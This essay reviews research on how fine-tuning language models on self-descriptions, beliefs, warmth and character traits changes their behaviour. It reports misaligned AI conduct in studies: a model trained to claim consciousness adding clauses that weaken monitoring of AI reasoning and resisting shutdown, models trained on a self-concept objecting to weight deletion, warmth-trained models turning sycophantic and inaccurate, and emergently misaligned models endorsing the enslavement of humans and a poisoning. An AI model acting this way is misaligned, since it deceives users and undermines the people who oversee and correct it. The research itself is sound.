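A more direct test is to get a commitment from a model and then give the model a reason to break it. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* did this with 96 scenarios from regulated fields. The model first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose between several actions, and finally responded to a challenge to its choice. In these runs, mentioned earlier, every model professed strong commitment and then broke it about 3–6% of the time.

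These gaps are small, so the models' commitments were mostly accurate. Because the commitments hardly varied, the "say-do gap" is just the rate of violations.

A more informative comparison from the same experiment removed the written persona and memories used in the baseline runs, which described an assistant that follows the rules under pressure. Removing them lowered Gemma's compliance from 97.1% to 91.2% but barely changed GLM's and DeepSeek's. All three models professed strong commitment either way. However, this comparison again changed the prompt rather than the models' training, and it relied on multiple-choice decisions and a single judge model.

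A model's words and actions can also differ simply because it fails to use what it knows when it acts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used the model's activations to estimate where it believed it was, and its choices to estimate which positions it valued. The belief-action gap is the value the model lost by making its actual move instead of the best move given that belief. Letting the model reason before moving cut the gap from 0.467 to 0.268. In three failures the researchers examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

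The experiment shows that a model can correctly state where a wall is and fail to use that information when it acts. Knowing where a wall is isn't a character trait, but an assistant that says it should check its answer, and then doesn't, may have the same problem.

### What happens when the models are trained

Most of this evidence comes from prompting or from comparing finished models. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. They asked the model whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to negative things such as weapons. They also asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Post-training reduced biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but it raised biased pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

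The details make this a less clear case of training that improved what a model professes and worsened what it does. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake in the pairing task, the trained model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time. Tests on the smaller Llama 3 8B suggested that the trained model was processing "black" and "white" as colours, so its learned caution about race didn't apply. Inserting activations from a text explicitly about race reduced its biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

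So post-training had changed more than the model's stated opinions, but the change depended on the model recognising that race was involved. This resembles the separate, narrow habits that the behavioural selection model allows for. But pairing words is a weak test of conduct, and Llama's post-training had many aims besides making the model sound unprejudiced.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2025) applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B and measured overt and covert bias against African Americans. They concluded that current methods are inadequate for reducing covert bias, and that supervised fine-tuning before preference training made a model's biases harder to change. This supports the view that training can fail to change conduct that the training signal doesn't target, though these methods rewarded preferred answers in general and not the display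 of a trait.

Blandfort and Pawar's training experiment is harder to fit with a strict separation between words and conduct. They fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour, to teach them to describe it accurately. The models got better at the kind of self-prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date.

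## Does training a model's first-person speech change what it does?

Wu and colleagues drew on clinical psychology when they trained models on first-person reactions written from a single belief about the self. In Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, people's core beliefs about themselves influence what they think when something happens, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and whether they try to do anything about them. If language models have learned this pattern from human text, teaching a model one of these kinds of response should change the others too.

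### Training on passing thoughts

The experiment used six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. The prompts combined 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, with ten questions that ask for an immediate reaction ("What went through your mind?"). GPT-4o wrote 343 short replies from the viewpoint of each belief (342 for lovable). At most 1.2% of the replies contained a word that names the belief.

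Wu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make six versions, one per belief, of each of ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. All six versions had the same situations, questions and instruction to speak as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, so only the replies differed.

To measure the effect, clinicians wrote a questionnaire of 96 situations, 12 for each of eight kinds of response in Beck's model. Each situation comes with six possible replies, one per belief. Nine clinical raters who didn't know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, where guessing would give 16.7%. The models wrote nothing themselves. The researchers calculated how probable each reply was according to the model:

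score(*r*) = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*r*₁) + log *p*(*r*₂) + … + log *p*(*r*ₙ)]

Here *n* is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the reply *r*, and each *p* is the probability the model gives one of those tokens, given the situation, the question and the earlier part of the reply. Dividing by *n* keeps long replies from scoring lower just for being longer. The highest-scoring reply counts as the model's choice.

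The main analysis covered five kinds of response: statements of the core belief, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. It excluded immediate thoughts, which the models had been trained on directly, and two other kinds that overlapped with the training questions. The share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from an average of 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, a gain of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points depending on the model. The models still chose another belief's reply most of the time, but the share rose in all ten models and for all five kinds of response. For coping responses, which describe what the person does, it rose by 8.3 to 22.2 points.

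### Simpler explanations

Ordinary side effects of fine-tuning don't explain the shift. In each of the three models with a neutral control, the version trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral version did, for all six beliefs and in all three repetitions of the training.

The questionnaire might also have resembled the training text. None of its 576 replies appeared there word for word, and only 1.7% shared a run of five words with it. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the third of items whose intended replies most resembled the training text moved by 39 points, compared with 15 for the third that resembled it least. Removing the closest matches in six models changed the estimates by no more than 2.2 points.

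Some training sentences may have revealed the belief. Two language models rated how easily the belief could be inferred from each sentence, and the researchers trained separate versions on the easier and harder halves. Training on the harder half had a weaker overall effect (17.4 points, against 21.7 for the easier half), but the effect spread to the untrained kinds of response in the same proportion.

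A general shift toward gloom or cheerfulness explained a large part of the effect, but not all of it. Among choices that matched the trained belief's tone, 46.4% to 51.9% were the trained belief itself, compared with the third expected from a change of mood alone. Tone alone explained about 30% of the variation in how a model's choices changed, and adding the specific belief raised this to 40%. Training on "unlovable" was an exception, since it raised choices of "worthless" more (13.7 points) than choices of "unlovable" (9.5 points). Clinical raters also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs, so part of the reason may be that the two are hard to tell apart.

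Training on a belief also made its opposite more likely relative to other replies of the same tone. For example, training on "incapable" made "capable" more likely relative to "worthy" and "lovable". The models apparently became more likely to talk about competence in general, as well as more negative about it.

A further check considerably weakens the questionnaire evidence. The researchers measured how probable each reply was after the bare prompt "Say something." and subtracted this from its questionnaire score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. Most of the shift therefore came from the model becoming more likely to produce such sentences in any situation. This doesn't rule out a belief, since people who think they are worthless may think so in every situation. But a model that had only learned a new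 way of talking would give the same result, so the tests of conduct matter more than the questionnaire.

### Whose words the model is learning

If the model had learned the sentences only as text, it shouldn't matter who was supposed to be speaking. Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways and measured how many percentage points the model shifted on kinds of response it hadn't been trained on.

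| Presentation of the training sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned the sentences about equally well in all four cases. Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet best, yet the worksheet changed its other answers least. Grammatical person doesn't explain the order of the effects, because the thought record is in the first person and had less effect than Sam's thoughts. Wu and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the model produces the reactions as its own replies, but the formats also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate that factor.

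This fits the persona selection model, according to which a reply is evidence about the character who gives it. But training on the worksheet still produced more than half of the effect, even though its text is nominally about nobody in particular. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements of Sam slightly more than their judgements of themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the reverse. Both changed their judgements of Jordan, who appeared nowhere in the training, by a similar amount, so they had partly learned a view of people in general.

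The effect was also more specific when all the reactions came from one belief. Replacing some of them with reactions from other negative beliefs reduced this specificity more than replacing them with neutral reactions did. As with persona vectors, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to the belief. Adding it to an untrained model reproduced, at best, 30% to 60% of the shift that training caused.

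### From answers to conduct

For each test of conduct, the researchers named in advance the pair of beliefs they expected to matter most. They ran the tests on five sets of trained models: three repetitions of Llama-3.1-8B, one of Qwen3-8B and one of Gemma-4-E4B. The table gives the negative belief's result minus the positive belief's, in percentage points, as a range over the five sets.

| Behaviour | Pair expected to matter most | Effect of that pair | Effects of the other pairs |
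|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of one's own | Worthless/worthy | −15.3 to −6.9 | −7.9 to −0.6 |
| Answering "I don't know" | Incapable/capable | +6.8 to +15.8 | −0.6 to +7.4 |
| Stopping after hearing that an answer is wrong | Incapable/capable | +9.2 to +13.9 | +0.1 to +12.5 |
| Expecting bad treatment from others | Unlovable/lovable | +11.6 to +14.7 | +8.1 to +12.3 |
| Giving up on hard problems | Incapable/capable | +9.4 to +20.9 | −1.6 to +14.4 |
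| Accepting an unfavourable division | Worthless/worthy | −18.5 to −0.2 | −26.1 to −1.1 |

The first two predictions held in every set. In situations that involved a need such as rest or fair treatment, "worthless" models were less likely than "worthy" ones to state the need and more likely to yield. "Incapable" models were more likely than "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Without that option, the two versions got about the same number of questions right, so the difference wasn't due to knowing less. On questions that both got right, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" version did. In Qwen3-8B, the probability was 20.3% for the "incapable" version and 3.6% for the "capable" one.

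The phrase "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies, and in 5 of the "worthless" ones, which had less effect on this test. The result is therefore unlikely to come from the model simply repeating a phrase from its training. But the comparison is with the "capable" version, so some of the gap could come from that version having become more willing to answer.

Other results were less specific to one belief. "Incapable" models were more likely to stop after hearing that an answer was wrong, but in Llama and Gemma "worthless" models were nearly as likely to do so. Stated confidence, giving up on hard problems, trust in others and accuracy on questions about social situations all got worse with negative beliefs in general. These effects look more like a change of mood than the result of a particular belief.

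The unlovable/lovable pair had no clear effect of its own. "Unlovable" models expected worse treatment from others, but the other negative beliefs had almost as large an effect. Conforming to a user's wrong answer, which the researchers expected this pair to influence most, didn't change at all. Contrary to prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions in a negotiation more often than those with negative beliefs. The difference was largest for the incapable/capable pair, rather than for the worthless/worthy pair, where the theory predicted the effect.

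The effect also weakened outside the training setting. The questionnaire shift fell to 44–88% of its original size when the models had no instructions or only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. The trained belief still stood out from other beliefs of the same tone in all ten models.

Putting the belief in the prompt, without training, reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and model tested. This is some support for persona selection, since describing a character and training one led to similar behaviour. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, which abstained more or stopped sooner only when trained.

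One change in behavior was unrelated to beliefs. The researchers wrote 40 messages as if from users in distress and compared the original models' replies with those of the neutral versions. The neutral versions suggested seeking help less often, by 33 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 in Qwen3-8B. This is probably because they had learned to speak as an ordinary person, who is less likely than an AI assistant to recommend a professional. A developer who checked only the emotional content of the training replies would not have noticed a problem.

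Like the questionnaire, all the main conduct tests are limited because they only compare the probabilities of set responses. The models never wrote an answer, used a tool or carried on a long conversation. Wu and colleagues also didn't test how the models responded to evidence against the belief, which would be the most important test of humility.

### Training a model to claim consciousness

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) did let their models write freely, and trained a different kind of self-description. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short answers in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings, while still calling itself an AI. Then they tested it on 20 preferences that didn't appear in the training data.

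The largest changes concerned self-preservation (shutdown, deletion of its weights, changes to its persona), autonomy, and the privacy of its reasoning. The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which the original didn't. It also said that it wanted lasting memory and that it deserved moral consideration. Its attitude to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and its wish for a physical body didn't clearly change. As a control, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to say it was running on a toaster, and Chua reports no significant change in behaviour. So teaching a model an odd claim about itself isn't enough to produce these preferences.

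Most of these results are about what the model says it wants, and Chua and colleagues warn that stated preferences don't always predict behaviour. They also ran some tests in which the model worked with a simulated user. One task was to improve a proposal for monitoring the written reasoning of AI systems for safety. When the user asked the trained GPT-4.1 for its contribution, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring.

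This conduct matches the preferences that the model expressed. But the model acted on them only when the researchers explicitly invited it to, and it didn't hide its intentions. The researchers never saw it subvert a task, and it went on helping with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences.

Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions, but less. A reader pointed out that in the collaborative tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no change on most topics related to safety research, such as monitoring its reasoning. Chua replied that such experiments usually give weaker results on these model families. So most of the evidence that claiming to be conscious changes what a model does comes from one model, which is well behind current ones.

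Critics of the study think GPT-4.1 already had views about how people should treat conscious AIs, and that the training led it to apply them to itself rather than giving it new values. One critic asked the original model how good or bad various kinds of treatment would be for a conscious AI in general, covering the same 20 topics. Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the preferences in the study. The test was one answer to one prompt, but the explanation is plausible, and Chua accepts that the preferences may come from pretraining.

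If the critics are right, the self-description still affected what the model did, by changing which of its existing views applied. The theory then has to explain why one set of views applied and not another. Pretraining text also contains many conscious AIs that are hostile to people, but GPT-4.1 didn't become hostile. If anything, it expressed more empathy towards humans. Chua says the reason is unknown.

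Chua also repeated the training on answers generated by GPT-4.1 itself, to test whether the effect depended on sentences the model would never have written. The preferences shifted more, perhaps because these answers were longer and said more about being conscious. Instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a stronger effect than either kind of training. The easiest interpretation is that the model is playing a conscious AI, but this doesn't settle whether the change is superficial, because according to persona selection, the assistant's ordinary honesty and helpfulness also belong to a character that the model plays.

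Training a model to deny consciousness may have less effect. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, tested 115 models and found that those trained to deny being conscious still drifted towards themes related to consciousness when they chose their own prompts. The training may have changed their vocabulary but not their choices. However, the themes included libraries and in-between spaces, which DeTure admits a human reader might take for imaginative fiction. DeTure also compared finished models instead of the same model before and after training, so it is unclear what the denial training changed.

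### Telling a model what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, removed preferences from the training data more strictly. They trained versions of five open models to identify with their weights, the process currently running, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that state what "I" refers to and when it ends. A filter removed anything that stated or implied a desire, an intention or a value judgement. For example, a model could learn that it ends when its weights no longer exist, but the dialogues never describe this as bad.

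The researchers then described a maintainer who proposes to end one of these things and keep the rest. Models that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did. Rejection of the equivalent loss rose by 52 points for models that identified with the running process, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In 14 of 20 cases, the models became less likely to reject the loss of something they didn't identify with, so the training had not just made them generally defensive.

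The models' choices also followed from the details of the definitions. In one scenario, the maintainer wants to shut down the model, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time when the replacement was an identical copy, because the same weights would survive elsewhere, and 18% of the time when it was an unrelated model. Untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

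In another scenario, the models could approve a spare copy of themselves that would not help with the task. Untrained models approved it 15% of the time, and models trained to have an identity that can exist in several places at once approved it 42% to 53% of the time. Nothing in the training dialogues recommends copying or survival. As with the claims of consciousness, the step from "this would end me" to "I object" must have come from something the models learned before this training.

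These were all multiple-choice decisions about imaginary events, and no model had tools or access to its own weights. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller effects. Making a decision is closer to conduct than describing oneself, but whether the models would act on these decisions is still untested.

### Rewarding talk of feelings

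The experiments above all train on examples. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward the display itself. They asked five small models questions such as "Do you fear death?" The original version of each model judged the answers, rating from 0 to 10 how strongly each one suggested desires, feelings or an inner point of view. It was told to ignore logical consistency.

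Extra training of almost any kind tends to lower a model's test scores. To allow for this, the researchers trained a second version of each model with the reward reversed, so that it learned to sound machine-like, and compared the two. The two versions talked about themselves in clearly different ways. When asked about the end of its existence, the first version of Qwen3-4B described a sense of anxiety, while the reversed version denied having emotions or a self.

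Differences on other tasks were mostly small. The versions rewarded for expressing feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA in all five models. They also scored 0.4 to 3.6 points lower on questions about social groups where the correct response is to say that the text doesn't contain the answer. When the text did contain the answer, they did slightly better. Rewarding the models for talking about feelings may therefore have made them a little less likely to say that information was missing, even though the rewarded answers had nothing to do with missing information.

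Ishikawa and colleagues also report that these versions resisted sycophancy better. They base this on a gain of 0.2 to 1.6 points in correct answers on a test where users sometimes stated an opinion. But the score also includes questions on which the user stated no opinion or a correct one. In every model, the share of answers that the scoring program could recognise rose by more than the share that were correct, so these versions may just have answered more plainly.

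When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the Llama model rewarded for expressing feelings changed its answer 2.9 points more often than its counterpart, and the Gemma model 1.6 points more often. The three Qwen models barely differed from their counterparts. The reported figure combines changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong, so we can't tell from it whether the models became more open to correction or just more likely to give in when challenged.

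The study gives little evidence that rewarding a model's wording alone greatly changes its behavior. But the largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers used the first saved version whose rating passed 7.5, so longer training might have had more effect. Each comparison is between two models trained in opposite directions, so it doesn't show which of them changed. None of the tests covers the behavior most obviously related to the rewarded answers, such as whether a model that says it fears death will resist being shut down.

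### Conduct that the words don't name

The clearest changes in behavior were often not closely related to the subject of the training text. Models that Wu and colleagues trained on text about late buses became less willing to answer factual questions, while training on reactions written from the belief of being unlovable had no clear effect of its own on how models dealt with other people. Wu and colleagues compare this with training for a warm manner, which can also lower accuracy. The effects seem to depend on what a model has learned to associate with people who talk in a certain way, which a developer can't tell from reading the training text.

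A model that learns to be timid instead of humble will more often say it doesn't know, even when it could have answered, and a judge scoring humility may well reward it for that.

The same sentences can also affect models differently. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user questioned the model's answer. In three runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the "incapable" version changed its answer more often than the "capable" one, by 11, 37 and 47 percentage points. The two versions barely differed in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

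## What does training for a warm manner change?

People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, tell white lies or avoid contradicting a friend. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) expected language models to have learned this pattern from human text. If the models have learned it, training them to write warmly should also make them less accurate, especially when the right answer contradicts the user.

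### Warmer replies, same content

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, spread evenly across factual questions, creative requests, coding, advice, refusals and other exchanges. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend. Its instructions, which the preprint prints in full, were to reassure the user, validate their feelings, use inclusive words like "we" and leave every fact unchanged.

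The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on these replies to produce warm versions of Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how much more likely a reply was to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". The new versions scored higher than the originals, and human raters also found them warmer.

All the models then answered, in their own words, questions from four tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories). The warm versions had higher error rates on every test, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. These are large increases, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a range of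 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst cases, since the average increase was 7.4.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark about feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
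| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Happiness, anger and closeness made no significant difference. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study gives an example of the errors. Most models call coughing to stop a heart attack a hoax, but a warm one called it "an interesting response".

Sycophancy explains only part of the change. The warm versions' error rates were about 7 points higher even when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points in the false-belief row come from the belief itself. Except on Disinfo, the researchers excluded replies in which a model said it couldn't answer, so the error rates don't show whether warm models became more willing to guess.

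### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, but the warm versions did about as well as the originals on school maths problems and a broad knowledge test, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

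In the most informative control, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o were trained to be cold instead, on concise and emotionally neutral versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of them. So in these three models, neither the conversations nor fine-tuning itself is probably the main cause of the warm models' extra errors.

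The control doesn't completely isolate warmth. Training on direct answers might help a model with factual questions, which would hide some of the damage that fine-tuning ordinarily does. Ibrahim and colleagues also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold GPT-4o than for the warm one, because the cold training was less stable.

Prompting the same three models to be warm, without training them, had a weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b.

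### Is warmth really the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training conversations cause the drop in accuracy, rather than the warm tone. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies as well as on warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the original replies and then for the warm rewrites.

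| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Averaged over the nine cases, training on the original replies lowered scores by 6.3 points, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues attribute both drops to the mismatch between long conversations and short test questions. Another possible reason is that the replies come from an early ChatGPT, so a newer model that imitates them may get worse whatever their tone.

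This is a serious problem for the claim that warmth makes small models less accurate, though less so for the results on larger models. The one model in both studies, Llama-3.1-8B, is also the one that lost general knowledge in the first. But Shi and colleagues trained on about five times as much conversation, counting repeats, and at twice the learning rate used for the open models in the first study, which should cause more general damage. Their explanation also doesn't account for the cold versions, which were trained on the same conversations and stayed accurate. Neither team ran the obvious next test of training the larger models on the original replies.

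The newer study also provides little evidence about whether training for warmth increases sycophancy. Its test covers politics, philosophy and research, and the untrained models already chose the user's stated opinion 94% to 96% of the time, so there was hardly any room for an increase.

A second experiment by the same team gives some evidence against warmth. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version was warm throughout, while the other was direct about maths, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm only in emotional support. Accuracy on factual questions changed little in either version. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek lost 23, 9 and 13 points. With a varied tone, Llama lost 8 points, Qwen gained 20 and DeepSeek lost 6.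 Some of this difference may come from the firm examples, which teach a model to correct people as well as to sound firm.

Shi and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, in which a judge model rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy, but also for understanding the user's needs and, with less weight, for general quality. The model's empathy rating in counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Honesty under pressure and accuracy on TriviaQA each fell by about 6 points, while scores on TruthfulQA and maths didn't change. This experiment comes closer to rewarding a display of warmth than the other warmth experiments do, but it was a single run with no neutral reward for comparison.

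### A people-pleaser, a trade-off or damage?

If the Nature results hold, training for warmth changed the models' conduct in the wrong direction. Their accuracy fell most when the user was sad, whereas a caring friend would take extra care over a medical question from someone who was upset.

On the persona view, the training made the assistant more like someone who wants to please. This would explain why users' sadness and false beliefs increased the errors, and perhaps some odd behaviour on plain questions. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were right and named the wrong politician, although the question as printed in the preprint contains no claim to agree with. But someone eager to please should also give in to harmful requests more often, and the warm models' refusals didn't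 change.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a narrower trade-off between comfort and candour. That trade-off could come from human conversations, or from earlier training in which raters preferred a pleasant answer to a correct one. This explanation fits the unchanged refusals, since a model could learn to soften bad news without learning to help with crimes. It explains the errors on TriviaQA less well, because a wrong answer about a politician doesn't comfort anyone.

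General damage would explain the trivia errors, and in the smallest models it may explain most of the lost accuracy. It doesn't explain why sadness made a difference and happiness didn't, or why the cold versions stayed accurate. More than one of these causes probably contributes, in proportions that vary between models.

The rewriting is another possible cause. The researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes weakened a correction while adding reassurance, the models were trained on examples of evasion as well as warmth.

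### Warmth that includes disagreement

The downsides of training for warmth seem to depend on what the warm examples show. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four small models on warm rewrites of ordinary conversations. Harmful answers became easier to get from two of them, which did not happen in the Nature study. When asked how to torture someone, one model described some methods and added, "I'm here for you every step of the way".

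The researchers then rewrote the users as blunt and sceptical, and the assistant's replies as warm but calming. Training on these pairs made all four models safer than the originals on both of the study's safety tests, and they still scored as warmer. Changing only the users also recovered much of the safety, but the models gained no warmth. Examples where the assistant stays warm with a hostile user without giving in could distinguish between the two kind characters in the worked persona update.

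The safety scores may be too high, though, because one test counts a reply as safe if it contains a recognisable refusal phrase. Cheung and Yang present the new model's answer to the torture question as a warm refusal, but it contains an apology, a question about what the user means and an offer to help.

Current models can combine warmth with firmness when a prompt asks for both. *FIGS* (2026) tests models for sycophancy over several turns and checks whether they acknowledge what the user has disclosed. It reports that a prompt asking for proportionate warmth and for holding a position under pressure cut sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models acknowledged users' disclosures at least as often as before. A prompt asking for a neutral, factual manner reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then often failed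 to acknowledge what users had told them.

### Training one trait and measuring the others

*Side Effects of Character Training* examines the same question for eleven traits, including goodness, lovingness, humour, sarcasm, sycophancy and a deliberately harmful "misalignment". A short list of statements, called a constitution, describes each trait. The researchers used eleven versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, one for each trait, and scored every version on all eleven traits. Each version had been trained to prefer the answers of a stronger model that was following the constitution for its trait.

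The scores come from a method introduced in *EigenBench* (2025), in which models judge one another. Two models respond to a moral dilemma without seeing the constitution. A third, which doesn't know who wrote the responses, picks the one that fits the constitution better. From many such choices, the method calculates each model's share *t* of the group's trust, giving more weight to judges that are themselves trusted. With *N* models, the score is:

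score = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(*N* × *t*)

Training on a trait raised the score for that trait by 156 points on average, which gives the trained model about 2.5 times the original model's share of trust. The gain was largest for sycophancy (241) and smallest for goodness (15). Training on any of the other ten traits, including lovingness, lowered the goodness score.

Under the loving constitution, the model should be kind, without harshness or judgement, while under the goodness constitution it should be honest even when the truth is hard to hear. A fall in goodness after loving training fits the warmth results. But training for humour and mathematical style also lowered goodness, so the effect isn't specific to warmth. The researchers' explanation is that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be good, so almost any further training makes it less good.

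The loving manner at least persisted across prompts. In a smaller experiment that combined three kinds of training with three prompts, training accounted for 95% of the explained variation in lovingness scores and the prompt for 5%. Training accounted for 43% of the explained variation in misalignment.

Sarcasm training had the most striking side effect: it raised the misalignment score by 140 points, more than training on misalignment itself did (115). The sample judgements suggest that at least some of this increase may come from how the judges read irony, rather than from a cynical manner leading to harmful conduct. In one dilemma, an AI system can hide its growing control over a city's traffic signals. The sarcastic model mocked the idea that hiding it would be ethical, and the judge took the mockery as approval of deceiving officials. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training,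 the sarcasm was more obviously a joke and the link with misalignment disappeared.

These results come from one small model and 200 dilemmas per run, which test stated choices rather than actions. The scoring also assumes that the models most aligned with a constitution are its best judges, which the researchers doubt for misalignment. The effects of trait training also depend on the base model. *Context Awareness* reports on models trained on the same eleven traits and then on harmful examples. Prior sarcasm training made Qwen 2.5 7B less prone to misbehave and Llama 3.1 8B much more prone.

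A developer who reads the training data may not foresee such effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention a set of business-skills examples that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. They built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with hidden side effects and asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects of some of them. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. These datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so the effects of typical training data should be easier to predict.

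## When narrow training makes a model misbehave widely, does its self-description follow?

In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. It is an extreme case of a side effect that is hard to predict from the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and a version of their paper appeared in Nature in 2026. They had been testing how much models know about their own habits, and they looked for wider misbehaviour because a model had given itself a poor rating.

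### The insecure-code experiment

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. They asked the trained model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, and it answered 15. It rated its own alignment, roughly how well its values match human ones, at 40. When they then asked it harmless questions, it said that AIs should enslave humans and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

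The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so the training hadn't simply removed its safeguards. Models that had learned to comply with harmful requests gave far fewer malicious answers to harmless questions than this model did.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The teaching control is more informative because the assistant's replies were identical to the harmful ones. The same code is helpful to a teacher who asks for it but sabotage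 when slipped into someone's project, so the models seem to have learned from what the code implied about its author.

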